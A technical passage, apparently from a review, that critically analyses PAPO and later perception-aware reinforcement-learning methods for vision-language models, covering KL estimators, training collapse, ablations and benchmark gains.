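The standard version averages 0.83 nats, which is exactly the KL divergence. This works because the average of masked/full over words sampled with the full image is always 1, which cancels the $-1$ in the estimate. The average of full/masked is not 1. With $P$ for the distribution given the full image and $M$ for the one given the masked image, the printed version averages

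$$\left(\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{M(x)}-1\right)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=2.25-0.83=1.42$$

The quantity in brackets is the chi-square divergence, not the KL divergence. Both measure the distance between two distributions, so the printed version also equals zero when the image makes no difference and is positive otherwise.

The two estimates differ greatly when a word is very unlikely under the mask. If the masked probability of "green" drops from 0.2 to 0.002, the standard estimate rises from 0.64 to 5.0, while the printed one rises from 1.61 to 393. The push on the policy, which is the derivative of the estimate with respect to the log of a token's probability, also differs greatly. At a masked probability of 0.2, the standard version pushes the full-image probability of "green" up with a strength of $1-0.25=0.75$, and this strength can never exceed 1 for a word that the image makes more likely.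 The printed version pushes with a strength of $4-1=3$, which rises to 399 at a masked probability of 0.002.

With a weight of 0.02, the standard push is 0.015, about one fiftieth of the push from an advantage of 0.82. The printed version would give a push of 0.06 at first and 8 at the lower masked probability, and the latter is ten times the push from the reward. GRPO's clipping doesn't limit either version's push, because it applies only to the reward part of the objective.

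Wang and colleagues write that they use the same approximation as GRPO's penalty, which implies the standard ratio, so the inverted one may be only a notation error. Anyone who trains with PAPO should check which ratio the code uses, because a weight that is harmless with one could be far too high with the other. They should also check that the code computes the ratio separately for each token. Wang and colleagues define it for a whole response, which multiplies the token ratios together. If the image made each token in a 100-token response 10% more likely, the ratio for the whole response would be nearly 14,000.

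Even the standard version is exact only for rollouts from the current policy. GRPO usually samples rollouts from a slightly older copy of the policy. Gu and Yao (2026), who study KL penalties in reinforcement learning, correct for this by weighting each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. PAPO's formula doesn't include this weight, but the error should be small if the policy changes little between sampling and update.

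### Divergence can rise without better perception

The divergence depends on two probabilities, and the same network produces both. Training can therefore increase the divergence by making "green" more likely with the full image or less likely with the masked image.

| Change to the policy | Probability of "green", full image | Probability of "green", masked image | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
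| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| More certain with the full image | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| Completely certain with the full image | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Less inclined to say "green" under the mask | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.91 |
| Almost never says "green" under the mask | 0.80 | 0.001 | 5.03 |

The policy gets better at answering the question only when it gives "green" a higher probability with the full image. But lowering the masked probability by 0.15 increases the divergence more than raising the full-image probability by the same amount. If the masked output stays fixed, becoming certain of "green" can bring the divergence to at most 1.61 nats, whereas lowering the masked probability can increase it without limit. The black squares are easy to detect, so the policy could learn to change its answer whenever it sees them without becoming more accurate about the banana.

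The standard estimate pushes the masked probability down exactly as strongly as it pushes the full-image probability up. An implementation can avoid the downward push by treating the masked probabilities as constants when it computes the update, but the published formula doesn't do this. Even with this change, updating the full-image output may change the masked output, since both come from the same weights.

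Whether the masked probability should be lower depends on what the mask hides. A diagram label that fits into two squares disappears completely 36% of the time, and a policy that still names it confidently must be guessing. But a banana that covers 200 squares keeps about 80 of them. A policy that recognizes colors well would still identify it as green, so the two probabilities would be almost equal and the term would be close to zero. The policy could increase the divergence only by becoming worse at recognizing a partly hidden banana.

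The term also does little for a policy that ignores the image. Suppose a photograph shows a blue banana, and the policy gives "yellow" a probability of 0.98 with or without the mask. The ratio is then 1, so the estimate and its gradient are both zero. PAPO amplifies differences that already exist, so it can't by itself make the policy start using the image.

The term also does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose all five rollouts say a ripe banana is "green" because the policy relied on the stem. GRPO then gives every rollout an advantage of zero, so the reward does not reinforce the error. PAPO still raises the probability of "green" if that word is more likely with the full image than with the masked one, which reinforces the misreading. The variant of PAPO built on DAPO avoids this case because DAPO discards groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong.

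To tell these cases apart, a trainer would have to record the full-image and masked probabilities separately, along with accuracy on held-out questions. If the divergence rises and the masked probabilities fall while accuracy stays flat, that suggests the policy has learned to react to the mask.

### Where the gains come from

In the ICLR version, Wang and colleagues report average relative gains across benchmarks of 4.4% to 17.5% overall and 8.0% to 19.1% on questions that depend heavily on the image. All the averages below come from the same nine scores, which include one for MathVerse and another for its vision-centric part, MathVerse-V. The policy answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, meaning it sampled words with the probabilities it had assigned to them.

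| Model | Baseline | Baseline average | PAPO average | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 | +2.00 |
| 3B | GRPO without the reference penalty | 50.18 | 53.15 | +2.97 |
| 7B | GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 | +2.88 |
| 7B | GRPO without the reference penalty | 61.30 | 61.47 | +0.17 |
| 7B | DAPO, collapsed | 55.01 | 63.16 | +8.15 |
| 7B | DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.27 | 63.16 | +0.89 |

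The 17.5% figure comes from comparing PAPO with DAPO at 7B, where DAPO collapsed late in training and ended up below ordinary GRPO. When Wang and colleagues added an entropy penalty to DAPO, its average rose by 7.26 points without any masked images, leaving PAPO 0.89 points ahead. Even this baseline was not fully stable, because the penalty only delayed the collapse.

Removing the reference penalty explains much of the gain over GRPO at 7B. When Wang and colleagues removed it from GRPO alone, GRPO improved by 2.52 points. They describe PAPO without the penalty as a 4.0% improvement, but they compare it with GRPO that still has the penalty. With the penalty removed from both, PAPO is only 0.17 points better overall, gaining 1.24 points on the vision-dependent benchmarks and losing 0.68 on the others. Averaging eight answers per question reduces sampling noise but not the variation between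 training runs, so the 0.17-point difference could easily disappear in a second run.

The 3B results are more convincing because PAPO improved on GRPO by 2.00 points without any entropy penalty, and all nine scores went up. With the reference penalty removed from both methods, the difference was 2.97 points, but only PAPO had the entropy penalties in that comparison.

#### The share of the counting benchmark

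The improvement is uneven across the 7B model's individual scores. The last column is from a PAPO run in which the entropy penalties were too weak and training collapsed late in the run.

| Benchmark | GRPO | PAPO, $\eta=0.05$ | PAPO, $\eta=0.01$, collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 40.18 | 40.25 | 39.95 |
| MathVista | 65.48 | 69.53 | 62.03 |
| We-Math | 68.12 | 66.79 | 65.19 |
| MMK12 | 72.26 | 72.52 | 69.71 |
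| MathVerse | 66.51 | 68.43 | 62.72 |
| LogicVista | 45.62 | 46.07 | 44.30 |
| Counting | 73.94 | 89.81 | 92.50 |
| MMMU-Pro | 35.17 | 36.63 | 38.01 |
| MathVerse-V | 61.71 | 64.97 | 59.77 |
| Average | 58.78 | 61.66 | 59.35 |

Wang and colleagues classify the last four benchmarks as vision-dependent. Counting, which tests counting objects in computer-generated scenes, accounts for 15.87 of the 21.04 points gained on these four, about three quarters. Without Counting, the average relative gain across all the benchmarks falls from 4.4% to 2.3%. For the 3B model, Counting accounts for about two thirds of the vision-dependent gain.

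Counting objects requires seeing them, so the 16-point gain on the counting benchmark is a real improvement on a visual task. But the collapsed run scored even higher on counting while falling below GRPO on seven of the other eight benchmarks. Its average still beats GRPO's, solely because of the counting score, so a trainer who watched only the average would have considered the collapsed model an improvement.

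Wang and colleagues also combined PAPO with NoisyRollout, a method that also trains on responses to slightly distorted images. With the 3B model, PAPO alone averaged 49.92, NoisyRollout alone 50.61, and the combination 51.89. Most of the combination's gain over NoisyRollout again came from counting, where the score rose by 9.94 points, while the MathVerse score fell by 5.13.

#### The effect of lower entropy

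The entropy penalties complicate the 7B comparison in another way, because the GRPO baseline had none. At a temperature of 1, a policy with high entropy sometimes samples a wrong word even when the right one is its most likely choice. Penalizing entropy makes these errors rarer, which can raise average accuracy even if the model perceives the image no better. This can't be the whole explanation, because a 7B model trained with a PAPO weight of 0.01 and no entropy penalties averaged 60.86, 2.08 points above GRPO. A GRPO run with the same entropy penalty on its full-image output would show how much of the remaining gain is due to PAPO.

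#### Questions with an image of pure noise

An irrelevant image might mislead a policy trained to depend on images. To test this, Wang and colleagues attached an image of random noise to every question in MMLU-Pro, a text-only benchmark of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 23.23 | 39.34 | 40.74 |
| 7B | 31.57 | 50.76 | 50.55 |

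PAPO did no harm here, but noise contains no objects or text that could suggest a wrong answer. A photograph of a different banana would be a harder test of whether the policy can disregard an image when it should.

The 3B model trained with PAPO scored 1.40 points higher than the one trained with GRPO, even without useful visual information. Some of PAPO's benefit at this size may therefore be unrelated to perception. Models trained with either method also scored 16 to 19 points higher than the untrained models, which fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that reinforcement learning on image questions teaches much that does not come from the images.

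On OCRBench v2, which tests how well models read text in images, PAPO scored 0.90 points higher than GRPO at 3B and 0.94 points higher at 7B. GRPO had improved on the untrained models by 6.18 and 3.42 points. Reading small text depends more purely on perception than solving a geometry problem does, so a large improvement in perception should have had a clearer effect on this benchmark.

### Perception errors counted by hand

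The most direct evidence that PAPO improves perception comes from Wang and colleagues, who sorted errors by hand into four kinds: misreading the image, faulty reasoning, miscalculation, and a final answer that contradicts the reasoning. They report 30.5% fewer misreadings with PAPO than with GRPO. In one example, the GRPO model assigns the label $x$ to the wrong side of a triangle, while the PAPO model assigns it correctly and solves the problem.

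Counting perception errors measures reliance on the image more directly than benchmark accuracy does, but it requires judgment. If a response names the wrong side of a triangle, the model may have misread the diagram, or it may have guessed the usual position of $x$ without using the image. Both count as perception errors.

Wang and colleagues also followed up on 60 problems where the GRPO model had misread the image. With PAPO, 41% of the answers were correct, 24% still contained a misreading and 25% contained another kind of error. So the final answer was often wrong even when the misreading was gone.

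The 41% overstates the effect of PAPO, because all 60 problems were ones that GRPO had failed. A model that samples its answers gets some problems right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so the same GRPO model would also have corrected some of them on a second attempt. Running GRPO again on the 60 problems would provide the missing baseline. It would also help to count the problems that GRPO solved but PAPO misread.

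Wang and colleagues also show that the PAPO model puts more of its attention on image tokens, especially those of prominent objects. This is consistent with greater image dependence, but a high attention weight shows only that a token contributed to the computation. The policy in the earlier example also attended to the banana's stem when it answered "green".

### How much of the image to hide

Wang and colleagues compared four masking ratios with the 3B model and a weight of 0.01. The *PAPO* page gives these averages:

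| Share of patches hidden | Vision-dependent benchmarks | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no masked image | 42.97 | 47.92 |
| 0.4 | 44.12 | 48.78 |
| 0.6 | 45.17 | 49.26 |
| 0.8 | 44.24 | 48.87 |
| 1.0 | 43.98 | 48.51 |

Every masking ratio improved on GRPO, and the overall averages differ by at most 0.75 points, which is too little to show that 0.6 is best without repeated runs. A completely black image, however, made training collapse sooner. Wang and colleagues also argue that it teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of its content. The policy can make its two outputs differ just by detecting whether the image is black, without using anything the picture shows. If some patches remain visible, the outputs can differ only because of the hidden patches or the black squares themselves.

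Wang and colleagues also tried masking the most important patches instead of random ones. They used DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without labels, to score each patch by how much attention it received from the others, then blackened the highest-scoring 60%. Random masking did slightly better, scoring 49.26 against 48.42 with the 3B model and 60.86 against 60.47 with the 7B model. The researchers suspect that hiding whole objects makes the model attend to all objects indiscriminately, while random masking leaves parts of each one visible.

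Their measurements give this explanation little support. They calculated how widely the trained models spread their attention over the image, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. On Geometry3K, the 3B models averaged 0.9520 after training with random masking and 0.9522 after training with the important patches masked. The difference was larger at 7B, but the model trained with random masks spread its attention more widely, scoring 0.9457 against 0.9401. Later methods choose the hidden region or the affected tokens more selectively.

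### Collapse

Because the divergence has no upper limit, a policy can increase it at the expense of everything else. This happened to the 3B model when the weight was raised from 0.02 to 0.04, despite the entropy penalties. Its overall average was 34.38, compared with 47.92 for GRPO. The average was 31.24 on the general benchmarks, compared with GRPO's 51.89, and 38.31 on the vision-dependent ones, compared with 42.97. The 7B model was more sensitive and collapsed at a weight of 0.02 unless Wang and colleagues added a safeguard.

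In one example, the collapsed 7B model is given a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 5 and one side of 2, so the missing side is $\sqrt{21}$. The model mistakes the missing side for the hypotenuse, calculates $\sqrt{29}$ and then fills the answer box with long, repeated strings of formatting code. A model that had not collapsed reads the same triangle correctly. The collapsed model misreads this simple diagram even though it had become more dependent on the image by PAPO's own measure.

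Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how closely responses to Geometry3K problems related to the question. It rated the collapsed model's responses about 18% lower than those of a GRPO model. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token, which suggests that a few tokens contributed very large values.

The formula may explain the formatting code. If the masked output stays fixed, the policy can increase the divergence most by writing something when it sees the full image that would be almost impossible under the mask. A token with a masked probability of one in a billion can contribute up to 20.7 nats, compared with at most 1.61 for "green". Such a token is more likely to be nonsense than a correct description of the image. The reward discourages nonsense only when the nonsense leads to a wrong answer, and a heavily weighted divergence can outweigh the reward.

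#### Warning signs

Wang and colleagues identify several changes that accompany a collapse:

- The perception loss drops sharply while the training reward falls.
- More and more tokens exceed GRPO's upper clipping bound.
- Entropy rises with both the full and the masked image.

A drop in the perception loss probably means that the divergence is increasing, since training minimizes losses and PAPO maximizes the divergence. Recording the divergence itself would avoid misreading the curve. The clipping signal makes sense because clipping stops the reward, but not the perception term, from pushing a token further.

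#### Four ways to prevent it

Wang and colleagues tested four safeguards on the 7B model at a weight of 0.02:

| Safeguard | Effect on the collapse | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model | prevented | 60.42 |
| Entropy penalty with the full image only | prevented | 61.12 |
| Entropy penalty with the masked image only | delayed | – |
| Entropy penalty with both images | prevented | 61.66 |

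The penalty on the full-image output seems to matter most. A penalty on the masked output alone only delayed the collapse, perhaps because it does not prevent the policy from becoming erratic with the full image. The size of the penalty also matters, since the model still collapsed at 0.01 but averaged 61.09 at 0.03 and 61.66 at 0.05.

The masked penalty may also stop the policy from taking the shortcut of lowering the masked probability. Wang and colleagues calculate entropy as the negative log-probability of the rollout's tokens, so penalizing it for the masked image rewards the policy for making "green" more likely under the mask, while the perception term rewards making it less likely. With $\eta_2=0.05$, the penalty pushes the logarithm of the masked probability up with a strength of 0.05. With $\gamma=0.02$, the perception term pushes it down with a strength of 0.015 if the code uses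 the standard ratio, or 0.06 if it uses the printed one.

With the standard ratio, the entropy penalty always outweighs the perception term, whose downward push can't exceed 0.02. The combined objective would then train the policy to predict its response from the masked image, moving the masked output toward the full-image output. Any benefit from the perception term would have to come from changes to the full-image output. With the printed ratio, the perception term outweighs the entropy penalty whenever the full image makes a token more than 3.5 times as likely. If the code instead calculates entropy over the whole vocabulary, a policy that confidently answers "yellow" under the mask satisfies both terms.

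#### Settings in a public implementation

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and training software, includes PAPO in its TRL library. The settings in its *PAPO Trainer* documentation differ from those of Wang and colleagues in ways that affect stability.

| Setting | Wang and colleagues | Hugging Face default |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the perception term | 0.01 or 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Share of the image hidden | 0.6 | 0.3 |
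| Penalty for drifting from the reference model | 0.01 with GRPO, none with DAPO | none |
| Intended entropy with the masked image | low | high |

Without the reference penalty, Wang and colleagues saw training collapse at a weight of 0.02 even with both entropy penalties, so they recommend 0.01. The library's default is 0.1, but the two weights are not directly comparable because the library hides less of the image, which should make the divergence smaller. The documentation includes no training results showing whether the defaults are stable. Hugging Face also describes the second entropy term as encouraging uncertainty under the mask, which would add to the pressure to lower the masked probability instead of counteracting it. Anyone reproducing the published results should set these values explicitly and check the sign of the masked entropy term in the code.

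## Choosing what to hide and which words to press on

PAPO blacks out random patches of the image, rewards the model for any change this causes in its output, and gives every token of every rollout the same weight. But random patches may miss the part of the image that matters, the change may be a reaction to the black squares, and most words in a response do not describe the image. Some later methods add a second altered image that should leave the output unchanged, some hide only the region that decides the answer, and others use the size of the change to choose which tokens get the most weight when training on the ordinary reward.

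### Adding an image that should not change the answer

A policy can satisfy PAPO by changing its answer whenever an image looks altered. Gao and colleagues try to prevent this with their Differential Visual Reasoning Policy (DVRP), which also shows the policy a noisy copy of the image. The objective rewards a change in output when patches are missing and penalizes a change when there is only noise. Let $P$, $M$ and $N$ be the policy's next-token distributions with the full, masked and noisy images. Then

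$$J_{\text{DVRP}}=J_{\text{GRPO}}+0.01\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)-0.01\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,N)-0.05\,(H_M+H_N)$$

where $H_M$ and $H_N$ are the entropies with the masked and noisy images. The noisy image is $\sqrt{1-\beta}\,I+\sqrt{\beta}\,\epsilon$, a mixture of the original $I$ and random noise $\epsilon$. The share of noise, $\beta$, starts high and falls almost to zero by the end of training.

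DVRP computes each divergence over the whole vocabulary, so the question of which ratio PAPO uses does not apply to it. It then sums the divergences over all the tokens in a response.

Suppose the policy gives "green" a probability of 0.8 when given the full photograph of an unripe banana. The table shows the reward, before weighting, for three possible reactions to the altered copies.

| Policy's reaction | "Green", masked | "Green", noisy | Reward for the masked image | Penalty for the noisy image | Net |
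|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer after any alteration | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Changes its answer only when patches are missing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Almost never says "green" when it detects black squares | 0.001 | 0.8 | 5.03 | 0 | 5.03 |

The noisy image removes the reward for reacting to every alteration. But black squares look different from noise, so the policy can still learn to react to the squares alone, and the reward for doing so has no upper limit. The policy can also be rewarded for misreading the image. If it reports the color of the stem instead of the peel, it can still earn the reward, because the stem is visible through the noise but not when the mask covers it.

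Gao and colleagues add the entropy penalties because a policy could satisfy the noise term by becoming equally uncertain about every word. They do not penalize entropy with the full image, although that penalty prevented collapse in PAPO. The noise term may make up for this, because it keeps the full-image output close to the noisy one, which an entropy penalty makes more certain.

#### How much the second image adds

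The 7B results below are average accuracies on six mathematics and four medical benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | Medical | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 70.4 | 65.4 |
| GRPO with the masking term | 64.0 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| GRPO with the noise term | 63.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| DVRP, both terms | 65.2 | 76.4 | 69.7 |

According to these figures, masking adds 2.7 points overall, noise adds 1.6, and the two together add 4.3. A second ablation in the same paper contradicts the mathematics column. On each of the six benchmarks, masking alone, noise alone and the two combined get the same score, and all three average 65.2. If those scores were right, adding the second image would not improve mathematics results.

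The baselines raise a bigger doubt. Gao and colleagues write that they retrained every competing method in the same environment. Yet all six of their mathematics scores for PAPO at 7B match those Wang and colleagues published, truncated to one decimal place, as do four of the six GRPO scores. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree this closely, so the matching scores probably come from the earlier paper.

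DVRP trains without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Wang and colleagues gained 2.5 points on their own set of benchmarks by removing that penalty from GRPO, and DVRP's lead over GRPO in mathematics is 3.2 points. If the GRPO baseline kept the penalty, much of that lead may come from removing it rather than from the altered images.

#### When noise is not harmless

In the medical results, accuracy depended on both the type and the strength of the alteration. With masking alone, it was 74.3 when the mask hid 20% of the image and 71.4 when it hid 60%. With noise alone, accuracy was 73.0 at the weakest setting and 70.1 at the strongest, which was slightly below GRPO without any added term.

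Gao and colleagues suggest that strong noise corrupts subtle signs of disease. If noise erases a small lesion, the noise term trains the policy to ignore evidence it should use, because it rewards the policy for giving the same diagnosis whether or not the lesion is visible. A trainer therefore has to check that people, or at least the starting model, can still answer the questions from the noisy images.

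### Limiting the reward for being different

A policy can increase PAPO's divergence without limit, and DVRP has the same weakness. *CPPO* (Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) replaces the divergence with a contrastive loss that compares two distances, one for each of two altered versions of the image. The first version loses information because the trainer blackens 80% of its patches or crops it to 30% of its area. The second should preserve the information, since the trainer changes only its color, sharpness, perspective or rotation.

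Let $d_-$ be the KL divergence between the outputs with the full image and with the image that lost information, and let $d_+$ be the divergence for the image that preserved it. The loss for one token is

$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{-d_+/\tau}}{e^{-d_+/\tau}+e^{-d_-/\tau}}=\ln\left(1+e^{(d_+-d_-)/\tau}\right)$$

with $\tau=0.1$. The second form shows that only the gap between the two divergences matters.

| $d_+$ | $d_-$ | Loss |
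|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 5.03 | almost 0 |

If masking the image already lowers the probability of "green" from 0.8 to 0.2, the loss is nearly zero. Lowering the probability further, to 0.001, reduces the loss by almost nothing, so training barely rewards the policy for producing nonsense that would be unlikely under the mask. But the policy can still get the full benefit from a small reaction to black squares. When the image makes no difference at all, the loss is high but its gradient is zero, so CPPO, like PAPO, cannot make a token that ignores the image completely start to depend on it.

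The limit seems to make training more stable. At a weight of 0.04, twice the recommended value, CPPO's average over four benchmarks fell from 38.6 to 35.2, which was still above GRPO's 34.7. PAPO collapsed at 0.04, although its weight is not on the same scale as CPPO's.

#### Which tokens receive the loss

In CPPO, Rezaei and colleagues apply the loss only to tokens that seem to depend on the image. They calculate how much the policy's entropy rises at each token when the image loses information, and select the half with the largest rise. They also skip every rollout whose advantage is not positive. CPPO therefore does not reinforce a misreading that every rollout in a group shares, whereas PAPO can.

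The entropy rule selects words that the policy becomes unsure of without the image, so it misses words where the policy switches to a different answer with confidence because of its language prior. With the photograph of the unripe banana, the policy gives "green" a probability of 0.8 and "yellow" 0.2. With the masked copy, the language prior reverses these probabilities. The entropy is 0.50 nats both times, so its rise is zero even though the answer has changed. If the prior were stronger and gave "yellow" 0.95, entropy would fall to 0.20 nats, and this token would rank near the bottom.

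Rezaei and colleagues offer a proof that a token depends on the image if its entropy rises when the image is damaged. The proof assumes that tokens that depend on the image share more information with the original image than with the damaged one. That may be true on average, but it does not guarantee that entropy will rise for any particular photograph.

To test the parts of CPPO, they trained a 3B model on Geometry3K and averaged its accuracy over four benchmarks.

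| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.7 |
| Contrastive loss on all tokens | 35.0 |
| Contrastive loss on the selected half | 36.6 |
| Selected half, only in above-average rollouts | 38.6 |

The contrastive loss alone adds only 0.3 points, while choosing the tokens and rollouts adds 3.6. Every run with the loss used an information-preserving image, so the experiment does not show whether that image is needed. Combining different types of changes seems to help, since the average was 37.0 with only color changes, 37.8 with only geometric changes and 38.6 with both.

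The share of selected tokens matters more. Selecting 5% gave an average of 31.6, worse than GRPO and barely better than the untrained model's 30.7. Selecting 25% gave 37.0, and selecting all tokens gave 36.2. The poor result at 5% may be due to the weighting. CPPO's printed algorithm divides the loss by the number of selected tokens, while the formula divides it by the length of the response. If the experiment followed the algorithm, each token selected at 5% got ten times the weight it would get at 50%, so the experiment changed both the share of tokens and the weight of each one.

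#### Whether the longer training pays off

CPPO needs two extra forward passes per rollout, one for each altered image, which made training the 3B model 39% slower. Rezaei and colleagues therefore also trained GRPO for twice as many epochs. This raised GRPO's average over four benchmarks from 38.7 to 39.5, while CPPO reached 40.5 in the original number of epochs. More computation could explain part of CPPO's improvement, but not all of it.

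Across seven benchmarks, CPPO averaged 40.0 at 3B, compared with 38.1 for PAPO. At 7B, CPPO averaged 48.2, compared with a reported 46.8 for PAPO, but PAPO's seven scores average 45.9, so the reported figure understates the difference. The paper's significance tests use variation between sampled responses, so they do not measure how much a second training run would differ.

Changes meant to preserve an image's information can also remove evidence that some questions depend on. Before training, Rezaei and colleagues confirmed on mathematics and logic benchmarks that each of these changes lowered the 7B model's average accuracy by less than 1.5 points, whereas the information-removing ones lowered it by more than 14. But their color changes can cut an image's saturation to a fifth, which leaves a triangle intact but makes a yellow banana almost gray. For questions about color, the loss would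 then train the policy to give the same answer after the evidence has nearly disappeared.

### Hiding only the decisive region

Random masks often miss the part of the image that determines the answer, but a trainer who knows which part that is can hide it alone. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of counterfactual pairs and, in an appendix, an exploratory reward based on this idea.

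#### The benchmark

VisualFLIP contains 687 pairs, made with four kinds of small edit:

- Cardinality edits change the number of objects, such as the tiger faces in a cluttered scene.
- Attribute edits change a visible property, such as a color or a printed value.
- Spatial edits move or turn something, such as a pencil line that passes a set of shapes in a certain order.
- Logic edits change a visible rule, such as the angle of a mirror in a diagram of a laser beam.

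Programs drew 515 of the pairs and computed their answers. The other 172 are mathematics problems that an image generator edited, and people checked every pair. Of these problems, Zhu and colleagues kept only those for which replacing the whole image with noise noticeably changed the probabilities of the answer options.

They measure pair accuracy, as Ye, Jiang and colleagues do with coordinate plots, and a second quantity called the collapse rate:

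$$\text{CR}=\frac{\text{pairs with at least one correct answer and the same answer twice}}{\text{pairs with at least one correct answer}}$$

The collapse rate measures how much a model's answers depend on the image, not whether they are grounded in it. A model that answers "yellow" for both the yellow and the blue banana has collapsed on that pair, but one that answers "yellow" and then "purple" has not, although its second answer is also wrong.

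| Model | Pair accuracy (%) | Collapse rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 51.0 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 |

Kimi K2.6 rarely repeats an answer, yet it solves fewer pairs than GPT-5-mini, which repeats itself far more often. Part of the difference may arise because a response that breaks off before giving an answer never counts as a collapse. The strongest of the 24 models do well on both measures, so vision-language models don't have to collapse as often as the small ones do.

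Training a model to use image tools did not solve the problem. Five models that other researchers built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning had pair accuracies of 7.1% to 10.6%, close to the original model's 9.2%, and collapse rates of 42.6% to 53.0%.

A control experiment tested whether models responded to the decisive evidence or to any edit. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of decisive edits and 2% of equally large irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% of decisive edits and 40% of irrelevant ones, which means that many of its changes were due to instability. Collapse became rarer as Zhu and colleagues changed more of the relevant objects, which suggests that models often miss small edits.

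The order of presentation also matters. When Qwen3.6-Plus received the edited image later in the same conversation, it repeated its first answer in 39.2% of the cases counted. Its collapse rate was 6.8% when it received the two images separately. The two rates have different denominators, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

#### The reward

Zhu and colleagues tried a reward called Grounded Masking Reinforcement Learning (GMRL), which requires a box around the decisive region of the image. The trainer mixes only the pixels inside the box with random noise, in equal parts. For each rollout, it then sums the KL divergence between the full-image and masked-image outputs over all tokens.

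In DVRP, noise over the whole image should leave the answer unchanged, while in GMRL, noise over the decisive region should change it. A policy that recognizes a green banana through the noise would score well on DVRP's noise term and poorly on GMRL.

GMRL does not use the summed divergence directly. It ranks the $G$ rollouts in a group from 0 for the smallest divergence to $G-1$ for the largest, and gives the rollout with rank $\rho_i$ the extra reward

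$$R_i^{\text{visual}}=-0.10+0.20\,\frac{\rho_i}{G-1}$$

With eight rollouts, the rewards run from −0.10 to +0.10 in steps of about 0.029. A divergence of 50 nats therefore gets the same reward as one of 5 nats if each ranks highest in its group. A correct rollout always scores higher than an incorrect one, because its total is at least 0.9 and an incorrect rollout's total is at most 0.1.

Using the divergence as a reward blocks part of PAPO's shortcut, because the update no longer directly lowers the probability of "green" when the image is masked. It only makes the tokens in high-ranking rollouts more likely.

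The small reward can still have a large effect when all eight rollouts are wrong, because they then differ only in their visual reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.065 in this case, so the rollout with the largest divergence gets an advantage of $0.10/0.065\approx1.5$. This wrong answer's advantage is nearly twice that of a correct answer in the five-rollout example. When four of the eight rollouts are correct, the same 0.10 changes an advantage by only about 0.2. Discarding groups whose answers are all wrong, as DAPO does, would avoid the problem.

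Zhu and colleagues write that ranking makes the score less sensitive to the length of a rollout, but it does not remove the effect. A longer response adds up more divergences and can therefore rank higher in its group, which a policy could exploit by describing the region twice. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that, with much longer training, the policy could still inflate its score by using unrelated words with high divergence.

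#### Results by category

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 2,000 steps on 10,000 examples from REF-L4, a data set of phrases with boxes around the objects they describe. Each cell gives pair accuracy on VisualFLIP, then the collapse rate, in percent.

| Category | Before training | GRPO | GMRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinality | 3.4 / 45.2 | 6.7 / 43.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 |
| Attribute | 12.8 / 61.2 | 16.4 / 50.4 | 17.8 / 45.3 |
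| Spatial | 6.7 / 53.6 | 10.2 / 50.3 | 12.2 / 49.8 |
| Logic | 11.0 / 35.2 | 15.4 / 32.6 | 14.4 / 32.9 |
| Unweighted mean | 8.5 / 48.8 | 12.2 / 44.1 | 13.7 / 42.6 |

The paper lists 9.2 and 53.0 as the averages before training, but it calculates those averages differently from the others. With the same calculation for every column, ordinary GRPO lowers the collapse rate by 4.7 points and GMRL lowers it by another 1.5. GMRL also adds 1.5 points of pair accuracy, or roughly ten more solved pairs out of 687. This difference may not be reliable because there was only one training run.

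The collapse rate fell most for attributes, which makes sense because an attribute usually belongs to one object that fits in a box. GMRL did slightly worse than GRPO on logic, and Zhu and colleagues explain that a visible rule may not lie inside any object's box.

With 16 sampled answers per question, GMRL produced at least one correct answer for 82.56% of the questions, compared with 79.65% for GRPO. With a single answer, GRPO did better. More varied guessing would also raise the chance that one of 16 answers is right, so GMRL's lead with 16 answers is weak evidence of better perception.

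### A bonus for answering better when frames are in order

For video, a trainer can change the order of the frames instead of hiding part of them. *Video-R1* (2025) rewards a policy for answering better when the frames are in order than when they are shuffled. This reward addresses the declining sensitivity to frame order that Xu observed during training.

The effect of the bonus depends on how it enters the advantage. Suppose three of five rollouts are correct and each of the three gets a bonus of 0.3. Their rewards rise from 1 to 1.3, the mean from 0.6 to 0.78, and the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.64. The advantage of a correct rollout is $(1.3-0.78)/0.64$, or about 0.82, the same as without the bonus.

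When correctness is the only other reward, a bonus that all correct rollouts in a group share has no effect, because GRPO cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation of rewards. The bonus can matter only if the rollouts also differ in another reward, such as one for format, or if the trainer omits the division. A policy could also earn the bonus by doing worse on shuffled frames rather than better on ordered ones.

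### Using the divergence to distribute credit

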